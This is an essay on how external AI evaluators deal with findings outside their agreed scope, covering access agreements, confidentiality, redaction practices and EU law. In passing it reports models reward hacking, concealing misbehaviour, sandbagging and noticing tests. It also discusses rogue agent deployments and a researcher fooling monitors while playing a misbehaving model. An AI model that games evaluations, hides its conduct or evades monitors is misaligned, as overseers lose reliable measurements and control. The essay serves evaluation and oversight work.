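# When AI evaluators may act on information they did not set out to find

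## What AI evaluators are hired to examine and what else they see

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its developer's statements about it are true. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta run many evaluations on their own models. They also give access to some outside evaluators, including nonprofits, university groups, commercial testing firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer and evaluator agree beforehand on the scope, meaning the questions, systems, dates and records that the evaluation will cover. While doing the work, the evaluator sees a lot of material that few people outside the company have seen, and some of it is relevant to questions outside the agreed scope.

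Only the developer and the evaluator sign the agreement, but others depend on the result. A regulator may receive the report or may have required the test. The public, including the hospitals and banks that buy the model, relies on whatever the developer and evaluator release. Affected third parties are people or organisations outside the evaluation whom a finding happens to concern, such as the owner of a website that a model broke into during a test. They may not know that an evaluation is taking place.

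People in the field use terms such as "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" only for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. It defines an "audit" as a systematic examination of evidence that assures others that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. The audits it proposes depend on deep access to non-public information, which most outside assessors do not have today.

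Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes another distinction, between producing facts and analysing evidence. A team that runs a model through hacking tasks and reports a score is producing facts, and so is a penetration tester who tries to break into a developer's network. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, was analysing evidence that mostly came from someone else when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the skills seem so different. The two jobs also expose people to different surprises. Someone who runs tests sees odd model behaviour or a system that does not match its paperwork, while someone who reads documents is more likely to notice an internal incident that the developer's public statement leaves out.

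### How an engagement runs, and why its scope is narrow

METR's pilot exercise of early 2026 followed a fairly typical order. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes negotiating agreements, getting technical access to each company's models, reviewing non-public information, and preparing a private report for each company. A public report came out in May. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The raw chain of thought is the unedited text a model writes while it reasons, which developers often hide from ordinary users or replace with a summary.

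Careful evaluators decide much of what they will examine before the first test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, exactly what they mean to measure, and which aspects they leave out. The Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this advice for automatically graded tests. UK AISI described going further in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff wrote and approved the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they connected the model. Its automated tests took a few days and its most intensive work took several weeks. A surprising result in the automated tests triggered the more intensive work, so the plan allowed for some surprises, at least on the subjects it already covered.

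Scopes are narrow for several reasons, not all of them self-serving. Developers worry about exposing their trade secrets and the personal data in their records. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that even ordinary query access can be enough to copy a model's abilities or extract some of its training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, wants outside assessors to have relevant documents and test results but "only the minimum information necessary". Evaluators also have little time, because the release date is often close. Finally, they have a scientific reason to fix the question before seeing any data. Someone who chooses the question afterwards can nearly always find a striking result, and unplanned findings carry that risk.

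Brundage and colleagues worry about developers' influence over assessments. Developers write custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

### Four kinds of incidental finding

An incidental finding is something an evaluator learns during the work that is outside the scope of the evaluation, or that no planned test was designed to find. The four kinds of incidental finding differ mainly in who else has a claim to be told about them.

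The most familiar kind is unexpected model behaviour. In June 2026 METR (2026) set out to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. This is called reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. METR treats none of these figures as a robust measurement, so behaviour the test was not built to measure kept METR from measuring the time horizon reliably. Although METR was testing capability, not the model's values or honesty, it also reported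 that the model concealed misbehaviour, based on its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared.

Evaluators find much of this in the raw chain of thought. They may see signs of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises, or says it recognises, that it is being tested. They may also see signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also found many cases of cheating.

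A second kind is an undisclosed fact about the model or its training. The developer may have changed the version halfway through the test, or the training data may have contained the test questions. The omission is often unintentional. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state because of a software bug, a configuration change, or quantisation (storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save computing power). Averages can hide the degradation. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI a list of assurance questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Because those answers came from the developer, the result rested partly on facts that METR could not check alone.

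Third, the evaluator may see developer conduct that contradicts the developer's claims. For example, a company might say it monitors all internal use of its models, while a log shows a month without monitoring. This differs from a disagreement about evidence. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger of models automating research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. This was not an incidental finding, because it answered the question METR had taken on.

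The last kind is harm to outsiders or exposure of their information. In some 2026 tests, AI agents ended up inside the systems of real organisations. A model may also reproduce a private person's details from its training data during an unrelated task. In either case, someone who never agreed to the evaluation may need to know quickly, whatever the evaluation was about.

### Concealment by the developer and concealment by the model

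When something is missing or looks wrong, the evaluator has to ask whether the developer or the model might be hiding something. A developer can withhold records, select favourable evidence, or supply a different model from the one it described. A model can sandbag, cover up what it did, or keep a relevant thought out of its written reasoning. If the model is concealing something, the developer is the obvious party to turn to, because it has the best tools and a strong interest in finding out. But if the developer is concealing something, telling it first gives it time to prepare an answer.

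Deception by a developer and deception by a model also call for different means of detection. Goyal and colleagues simulated both. In one experiment, a developer passed off a model's response to a different input as its real response. In another, the evaluator had to spot lies told by language models. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching the swapped responses. For catching the lies, access to a single internal layer was crucial, while more queries and more computing power helped modestly. The models in the swapping experiment were small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Ruling out deception by a real developer is harder still. Brundage and colleagues reserve that for the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

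A developer can also unintentionally cause a model to conceal information. METR credits OpenAI with not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, since a model penalised for what it writes may stop writing it. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol remarked on being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have noticed tests less often or noticed them without writing it down.

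### Five things an evaluator can do

An evaluator who finds information they did not set out to find can record it, investigate further, tell the developer, tell a regulator or an affected party, or publish it. Each step needs a stronger justification than the last, because it commits the evaluator further and does more damage if they have misread the evidence.

In a hypothetical case, a developer hires an evaluator for three weeks to measure a new model's skill at cyber tasks. The agreement names the version the developer is about to release. In the first days, the evaluator sees that the model's raw chain of thought on several tasks describes them as a capability test and discusses what a high score would lead to. The evaluator also notices that scores on a small trial set are well below the developer's own figures, and that the version label on the model's replies does not match the one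 in the agreement.

Recording this observation needs almost no justification. The evaluator saves the transcripts, the label, the settings and the times, as the International Network recommends for every run. The note should describe what the evaluator saw ("the model wrote that this looked like a test") and leave out the interpretation ("the model is sandbagging"), which the evidence does not yet support.

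Investigating takes time and computing power and may go outside the scope, so the evaluator needs a reason to think the matter affects the result. The gap between its scores and the developer's is such a reason, and the Network tells evaluators to look into substantial gaps. The three possible explanations predict somewhat different results. A degraded copy of the model would probably do worse on harmless subjects too, while a sandbagging model might do worse mainly on the cyber tasks. A different version might also differ in style or general knowledge, and its cyber scores could be higher or lower. The evaluator can rerun the trial set, add some unrelated questions, and compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it does not. That last comparison is weak evidence by itself, because hard tasks might both lower the score and prompt the remark. The model may also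 recognize a test without mentioning it.

An odd label alone is not enough reason to tell the developer. The evaluator should first rule out its own mistakes and be able to state the problem precisely. Often a message will resolve the matter, as when an engineer replies that the team switched versions and forgot to say so. But if the developer switched versions deliberately, the message warns it that the evaluator has noticed. And if the developer responds to a report of the model's remarks about testing by training the model not to make them, later evaluators lose that signal. Evaluators also keep some information from developers. UK AISI wanted to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full methods, and it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might bear on national security.

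To go to a regulator, the evaluator would need to find that the mismatch persists, that the developer's explanation fails, and that someone outside is relying on the wrong version. If the developer has told an agency that outsiders tested the release model, for example, the agency holds a false belief that matters, and the evaluator may be the only party able to correct it. The remarks about testing would not by themselves justify going to a regulator. They belong in the ordinary report, where the Network advises evaluators to disclose them next to the scores and discuss how they affect the result.

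Published claims reach competitors, customers and attackers at once, and no later correction reaches all of them. An evaluator would need evidence to accuse the developer of swapping the model, and that evidence would have to be something it can show and that holds up against the developer's reply. It would need far less evidence to say that it could not confirm which version it had tested, because that statement describes only what the evaluator knows and makes no claim about the developer's motives.

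The order holds for any one finding, but evaluators need less evidence to act when the finding is urgent. If the model in the example had been breaking into a stranger's server, the evaluator could rightly have warned the owner within the hour, on evidence much too weak to justify publicly accusing the developer.

### What confidentiality buys

Most of the access that makes an evaluation informative comes with confidentiality terms. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and accounts of OpenAI's internal incidents. In return, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. Evaluators who work without such terms see only what any customer sees. METR labels twelve of the fifteen model evaluations on its list "partnership". The other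 three, done without company involvement, all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Qwen.

One reader who replied to Shlegeris compared the evaluator's position to having a sibling who tells you everything and then does something seriously wrong. If you tell your parents, your sibling will stop confiding in you, but if you keep quiet, you are partly complicit. The reader also compared it to the position of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and, in the reader's account, stayed quiet because the client was too big to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was worrying, but said that Redwood mostly avoids it because losing its official ties to developers would be "a bummer" rather than a threat to its existence. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one pressure, but it accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from developers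 and could hardly do the same work without them.

Evaluators with access to non-public material may still disagree with the developer. METR used such material to reach its public criticism of Anthropic's report. METR also says that OpenAI's review of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it informally understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public facts. If a developer used such a right and the evaluator kept quiet, readers could not distinguish that evaluation from one in which the right was never used. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

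## What access agreements let evaluators see and publish

An access agreement, such as the one METR worked under when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, sets how much an evaluator can see and what it may disclose. Few of these agreements are public, though OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts. One excerpt makes the agreement's own terms confidential, which helps explain why so few have been published. Other evidence comes from a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, the principles of one organisation that follows it, and METR's notes on how it produced its reports.

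These documents are good evidence of what the parties have promised each other, but weaker evidence of what happens when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. They also probably make the field look better than it is, because an organisation with poor terms has little reason to publish them.

### What each kind of access reveals

Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it intends to release or considers ready for production. The most limited access developers offer is to a model's outputs, but an evaluator who sees only these can still notice odd behaviour, a private person's details in an answer, or a changed version label.

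Well-chosen tests can reveal undisclosed facts about a model's training even when an evaluator sees only its outputs. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology and how well their safeguards work, keeps one set of tasks private and regularly compares a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that others have seen. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. The comparison cannot show how the tasks got into the training data, because they may have leaked onto the public internet, so SecureBio also adds canary strings (distinctive text that makes a leaked document easy to find) and checks for leaks. The evaluator still cannot tell whether the developer knew the tasks were in the training data.

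SecureBio also asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. These versions answer requests that the public model refuses, so an evaluator may come across a dangerous ability in a subject it was not testing.

The raw chain of thought adds evidence about why a model acted as it did. METR and Apollo Research have had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In one example from the playbook, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that a high score might block its release or lead to training that removed the ability. The model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a related task. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have reported no problem. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning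 that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the counterfactual samples. The scores are still reassuring, but weaker evidence about how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

Some evaluators want access to the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activity inside the network as it runs. Goyal and colleagues found such access decisive for catching a developer who passes off one response as another. OpenAI's list of the forms of access for outside testers does not include weights. Official evaluators in Europe may get more access. According to the advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules cover access to the weights, the hosting infrastructure, and everything a provider's own employees can reach. An evaluator with that much access could check for itself which version of a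 model is running.

Evaluators can also learn about a model's internals by asking the developer. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used such information about architecture to conclude that the most capable model at each of the four companies it assessed could not do long step-by-step reasoning outside its chain of thought. This makes the chain of thought more useful for monitoring hard tasks, but METR relied on the companies for the architectural facts.

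To assess a developer's own conduct, an evaluator needs access to its documents and staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an unusually full list of what METR received. Anthropic argued in its report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and evidence behind an internal decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It also interviewed key employees.

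METR then asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions its review would depend on, and followed up on some of the answers. It asked how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors and how much training pressure might have affected the chain of thought. It also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish the checklist answers, so it published the questions.

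Conversations with staff can also expose mistakes that no test of the model would reveal. Anthropic's next sabotage report described Claude Opus 4.6 as much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. While preparing METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers learned from Anthropic that the experiments behind this finding had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR reported publicly that it had become slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

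### The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio helped develop it, and explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it meets the standard on access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information.

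SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It discloses which configurations it had access to. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess a relevant ability or safeguard, it says so in the public report. This is useful even when the evaluator has found nothing, because readers learn what it could not adequately assess.

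The rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern money. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes declines funding, and it discloses which. It does not accept payment that depends on the results or let developers control its research. OpenAI's policy is also never to make payment depend on the results. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline.

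Analytic autonomy means that SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction. SecureBio also commits to describing the tests, the software and settings, the results, and its period of access, except for sensitive information.

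Of SecureBio's rules, those on redaction matter most for incidental findings. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause harm, and it may consult academics, civil society groups and governments about what qualifies. It also withholds protected intellectual property. Developers have no authority to redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the removal materially affects the assessment's conclusions.

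These are strong commitments, but a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential. Suppose an evaluator measuring a model's knowledge of virology learns that the developer trained it on a dataset it had publicly promised not to use. The developer would probably call its training data a trade secret, and the evaluator would call the broken promise an unfavourable finding. Because SecureBio forbids redaction for the purpose of concealment, the evaluator would have to judge the developer's motive, and the developer may want both to protect a trade secret and to hide the broken promise. One solution would be to publish that the developer broke its promise but leave out the details of the dataset.

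The statement about redactions might not help here either, because it covers only whether the missing material affects the assessment's conclusions. In the example, the conclusions are about virology, and the measured score might be the same whether or not the developer broke its promise. The evaluator could remove the discovery and truthfully report that the redaction did not affect the conclusions.

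SecureBio adds some practices of its own. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes a separate report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its opinion. Its principles include no procedure for handling out-of-scope findings or for warning a regulator or an affected third party. AEF-1 itself may still contain such procedures, since SecureBio presents only key examples from the standard.

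### OpenAI's contract terms and playbook

The excerpts OpenAI has published from its agreements give the developer far more control. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and differences in their wording suggest that they come from more than one agreement, so a particular evaluator may have signed different terms.

One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve it in writing before any publication or disclosure. OpenAI's accompanying explanation describes this review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit OpenAI to those reasons for refusing.

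The definition of confidential information is very broad. It includes anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the evaluator "has or obtains access" to in connection with the work, whether or not anyone at OpenAI meant to show it. It also includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. The word "discovered" is the closest the excerpts come to mentioning incidental findings, but the definition already covers such findings, so OpenAI would not need a separate clause to keep them confidential.

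Suppose an evaluator hired under these terms to measure a model's cyber skills learns from a log that there was no internal monitoring for a month. The evaluator can raise this with OpenAI but cannot tell a customer or a journalist. The evaluator may also use the information only to perform the services it was hired for, so investigating the gap on its own initiative might breach the agreement even if it told nobody.

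One excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires. The evaluator must then make reasonable efforts to limit what is disclosed, seek confidential treatment, and let the other party take part in the proceeding. This exception would not cover a voluntary warning to a regulator or to the owner of a website that a model had broken into. To give one, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission or a statute that overrides the contract.

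The restrictions loosen over time. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Under the definition of "Non-Public Models", outputs also stop being confidential once the version that produced them is available to the public. But evaluators often test early snapshots or versions without safeguards, which the developer may never release. Read literally, the definition would keep their outputs confidential even after the finished model is on sale.

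OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is mainly about making test results trustworthy. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test is meant to support a claim about how capable a model is at its best, how it compares with another model, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators should then describe the set-up and check for reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging, and contamination (test questions or answers that the model has already seen or can look up). OpenAI wants them to review samples for these problems in every assessment.

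OpenAI gives METR's test of GPT-5.4 as an example. The model first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Reviewers found that some successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting them. The playbook recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision.

An evaluator who follows this advice will report much unexpected model behaviour, but only behaviour that affects the score. A model that completed its task honestly but printed a stranger's medical record along the way would pass every check. The playbook also has no procedure for evidence of developer misconduct. It comes closest to addressing such findings in a footnote, where OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment and adds that set-ups for longer tasks may change the kinds of unintended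 behaviour evaluators need to monitor.

This silence may partly reflect the job that developers have in mind for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods, and supplement a company's expertise. OpenAI calls some of its outside evaluations "open-ended", but by this it means that evaluators apply their own methods to a particular capability that the two sides have already agreed on.

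Government guidance has not settled what evaluators may share about findings they did not plan for. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to explain why they developed an evaluation, what it is supposed to show, and in which contexts its results apply, which helps readers interpret planned results. UK AISI's account of a discussion among government institutes lists what evaluators should share as an open question. The institutes were mostly concerned about revealing methods that would help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

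### How METR dealt with redactions

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports, Anthropic gave up some control over what readers learn about redacted text. For the 2025 report, it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether any of the removed material affected METR's disagreements with the report.

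The 2025 redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. METR found them justified overall, but asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence that METR was relying on about how Opus 4 differed in capability from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 and some details on the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. It did not publish the figures, but readers could see that part of METR's agreement depended on facts they did not have.

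For the Opus 4.6 report, METR reviewed five redactions. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety redaction was made partly for operational security. It thought some information from one passage could have been published with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

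A review of this kind is much more informative than a general assurance that nothing important is missing. But it covers only passages that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included other facts it gave METR privately in answer to more than two dozen questions. Some of those facts changed METR's review. For example, METR dropped an objection about the model's increased willingness to help with AI safety research after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Readers know that METR accepted the explanation, but they cannot judge it themselves.

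In another case METR did publish what it had learned privately. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed on 4% of them. METR reported the failure and said that a basic human check of the unscanned environments had substantially reduced its uncertainty.

Reviewing a draft also lets the developer fix problems before the public sees them. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says that Anthropic addressed some of the issues and that some in the final list were new. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers of the final review see fewer of the developer's original mistakes.

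In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report. It published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and told readers to refer to the original. The original records that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. Readers might never have learned of this mistake if METR had published only its final opinion of a corrected report. METR also kept separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and promised to update its opinion if changes to the public text affected it.

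### The Frontier Risk Report

METR gained more independence in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. After receiving their private reports, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

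METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not make it very robust. This conclusion is about the industry as a whole. The companies could ask METR to anonymise non-public information about them, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, so the report gives little help to a customer who wants to know which company had the weakest monitoring.

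METR acknowledges that, as a concession, it let any company leave the pilot without public notice until that company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. The four named companies deserve credit for staying, but the published evidence comes only from developers willing to accept the result.

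The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR decided what counted as important and calls this a subjective judgment. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these removals or qualify the statement because of them. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

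METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. An evaluator has good reason to leave out a claim it cannot defend. Incidental findings are more likely to fall short on relevance, since most of them are by definition about something other than the core assessment. If METR had found solid evidence that one company had misled its customers about privacy, the pilot's rules would have let that company withhold the non-public facts, and the redaction statement could have stayed the same.

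### Changing the scope midway

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by the confidence they can support. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, which can catch mistakes and contradictions in the evidence available during the visit. It takes some of the company's evidence on trust and cannot detect changes the developer makes later. Continuous verification could catch those changes, and at the highest level it should hold up even when the developer tries to deceive the auditor, for example by faking evidence or showing only some of it. Brundage and colleagues think only the lower two levels are feasible so far, so evaluators who find something odd today usually have limited time and incomplete means to check it.

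Under those conditions, there is a good case for letting evaluators change the scope midway, because they cannot list every useful question before they see the evidence. METR could ask detailed questions about the deceptive persona in early snapshots of Opus 4 because Anthropic had shared internal material and was willing to answer. With a fixed scope, a dishonest developer would also know where evaluators will not look. Evaluators still need to guard against picking out striking results after the fact, which they can do by reporting planned tests separately from follow-up work and repeating surprising results before relying on them.

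The main objection to a wider scope is that developers will give less access if they cannot predict what evaluators will examine. If they withheld the raw chain of thought, for example, evaluators might notice fewer incidental findings than before. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes how security concerns already make many model providers hesitant to grant deep access. Developers also have most of the bargaining power. Researchers who probe models without an agreement may lose access or face legal threats, according to earlier work reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and some have called for a safe harbour to protect them.

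METR's pilot is some evidence that evaluators can gain access without giving up editorial independence. METR reports that the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had in earlier evaluations. But the companies kept the right to withdraw without public disclosure and to withhold their own information, and they might not have agreed to the same access without those protections. The evidence is also limited to one pilot with four willing companies.

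An agreement can deal with incidental findings without giving evaluators any more access, by keeping the tests narrow and adding a clause on what happens when the evaluator comes across something else. The clause could name a contact at the developer who does not run the product team, and set a deadline for a response. It could also let the evaluator warn an affected third party immediately if harm is under way, and go to a regulator if the developer does not respond to serious evidence, while still protecting trade secrets in every case. The developer would lose some control, but it would know in advance which kinds of finding could be shared outside the company and who would receive them.

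Evaluators need some privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that without it, outsiders cannot fully trust an evaluation's independence or results. A developer that can read every test as it runs learns what the evaluator has noticed before the evaluator has finished checking it. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention" when they need it, meaning that it does not keep their data. SecureBio gives companies only summary scores on its private tasks and withholds the solutions. Both measures protect the tests, and zero-data retention could also give an evaluator time to rule out its own mistakes before raising an incidental finding.

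### Evaluators inside a developer

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access. A METR researcher did something similar at Anthropic for a few weeks, using the company's internal systems to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR reports that the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models, which do much of their planning in writing.

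METR was able to publish this. It lists the project among its publications for March 2026 and first discussed some of the findings in the *Frontier Risk Report*. The result was unflattering to Anthropic, so its publication is a modestly encouraging precedent. But METR notes that an Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration, and the researcher was assigned only to find weaknesses in the monitoring. The case does not show what Anthropic would have allowed METR to publish about a problem elsewhere in the company.

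That question comes up more often for an embedded evaluator than for a visiting one. Someone who works in the building for months will hear about delayed projects, security incidents, disagreements over a release, and customers' complaints. Much of this will fall outside the evaluation, and some of it may contradict what the developer has told the public. Under wording like OpenAI's, all of it would count as information obtained in connection with the work, including anything the evaluator overheard. Unless the law required disclosure, the evaluator could raise a problem only with the company.

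## Legal and professional duties to report unexpected findings

OpenAI's published contract terms make an exception for disclosures that a law requires, but the law currently requires very little of evaluators. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. None of these laws requires an evaluator working for a developer to report an unexpected finding to a regulator. They differ more in what an evaluator may report and how well they protect someone who does.

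Accountants, competition inspectors and doctors have dealt with unexpected findings for decades. Their rules are more detailed than those for AI evaluators, but they depend on institutions that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Since August 2025 these providers have had to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an evaluator notices that a model hides what it is doing,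 but this has led to none of these results, the provider probably has no incident to report.

An evaluator can also work for the regulator. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this, and its request for access must state the purpose and reasons. An appointed expert who finds something odd can tell the Commission, which is the client. But the Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the expert could not tell a journalist. The Act has no rule on what experts should do with findings outside the stated purpose. The closest provision lets its scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when the panel suspects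 that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

For individuals, the most useful protection is the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a developer's employees, self-employed people, and anyone working for the developer's contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. A member of an evaluation team would normally qualify. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can report it inside the organisation or to an authority. The directive protects going public only in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Someone who reports properly does not breach a confidentiality agreement, and a contract cannot waive the protection.

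The directive permits reports without requiring them, and it covers only breaches of law. In the earlier example of a developer that trained on a dataset it had publicly promised not to use, the evaluator would have to show reasonable grounds to believe that breaking the promise also breached the AI Act or another EU law the directive covers. Strange behaviour by a model is even less likely to qualify.

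The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The Code also sets deadlines for a developer's first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

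Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access for monitoring a model after its release, and not to retaliate against them for testing it or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, look at users' confidential data, or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is much better for evaluators than the OpenAI terms described earlier, which let the company refuse approval indefinitely. But these promises are part of the Code's rules on monitoring released models, so an evaluator who sees an unreleased model or internal records will usually still depend on a contract.

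### State laws in the US

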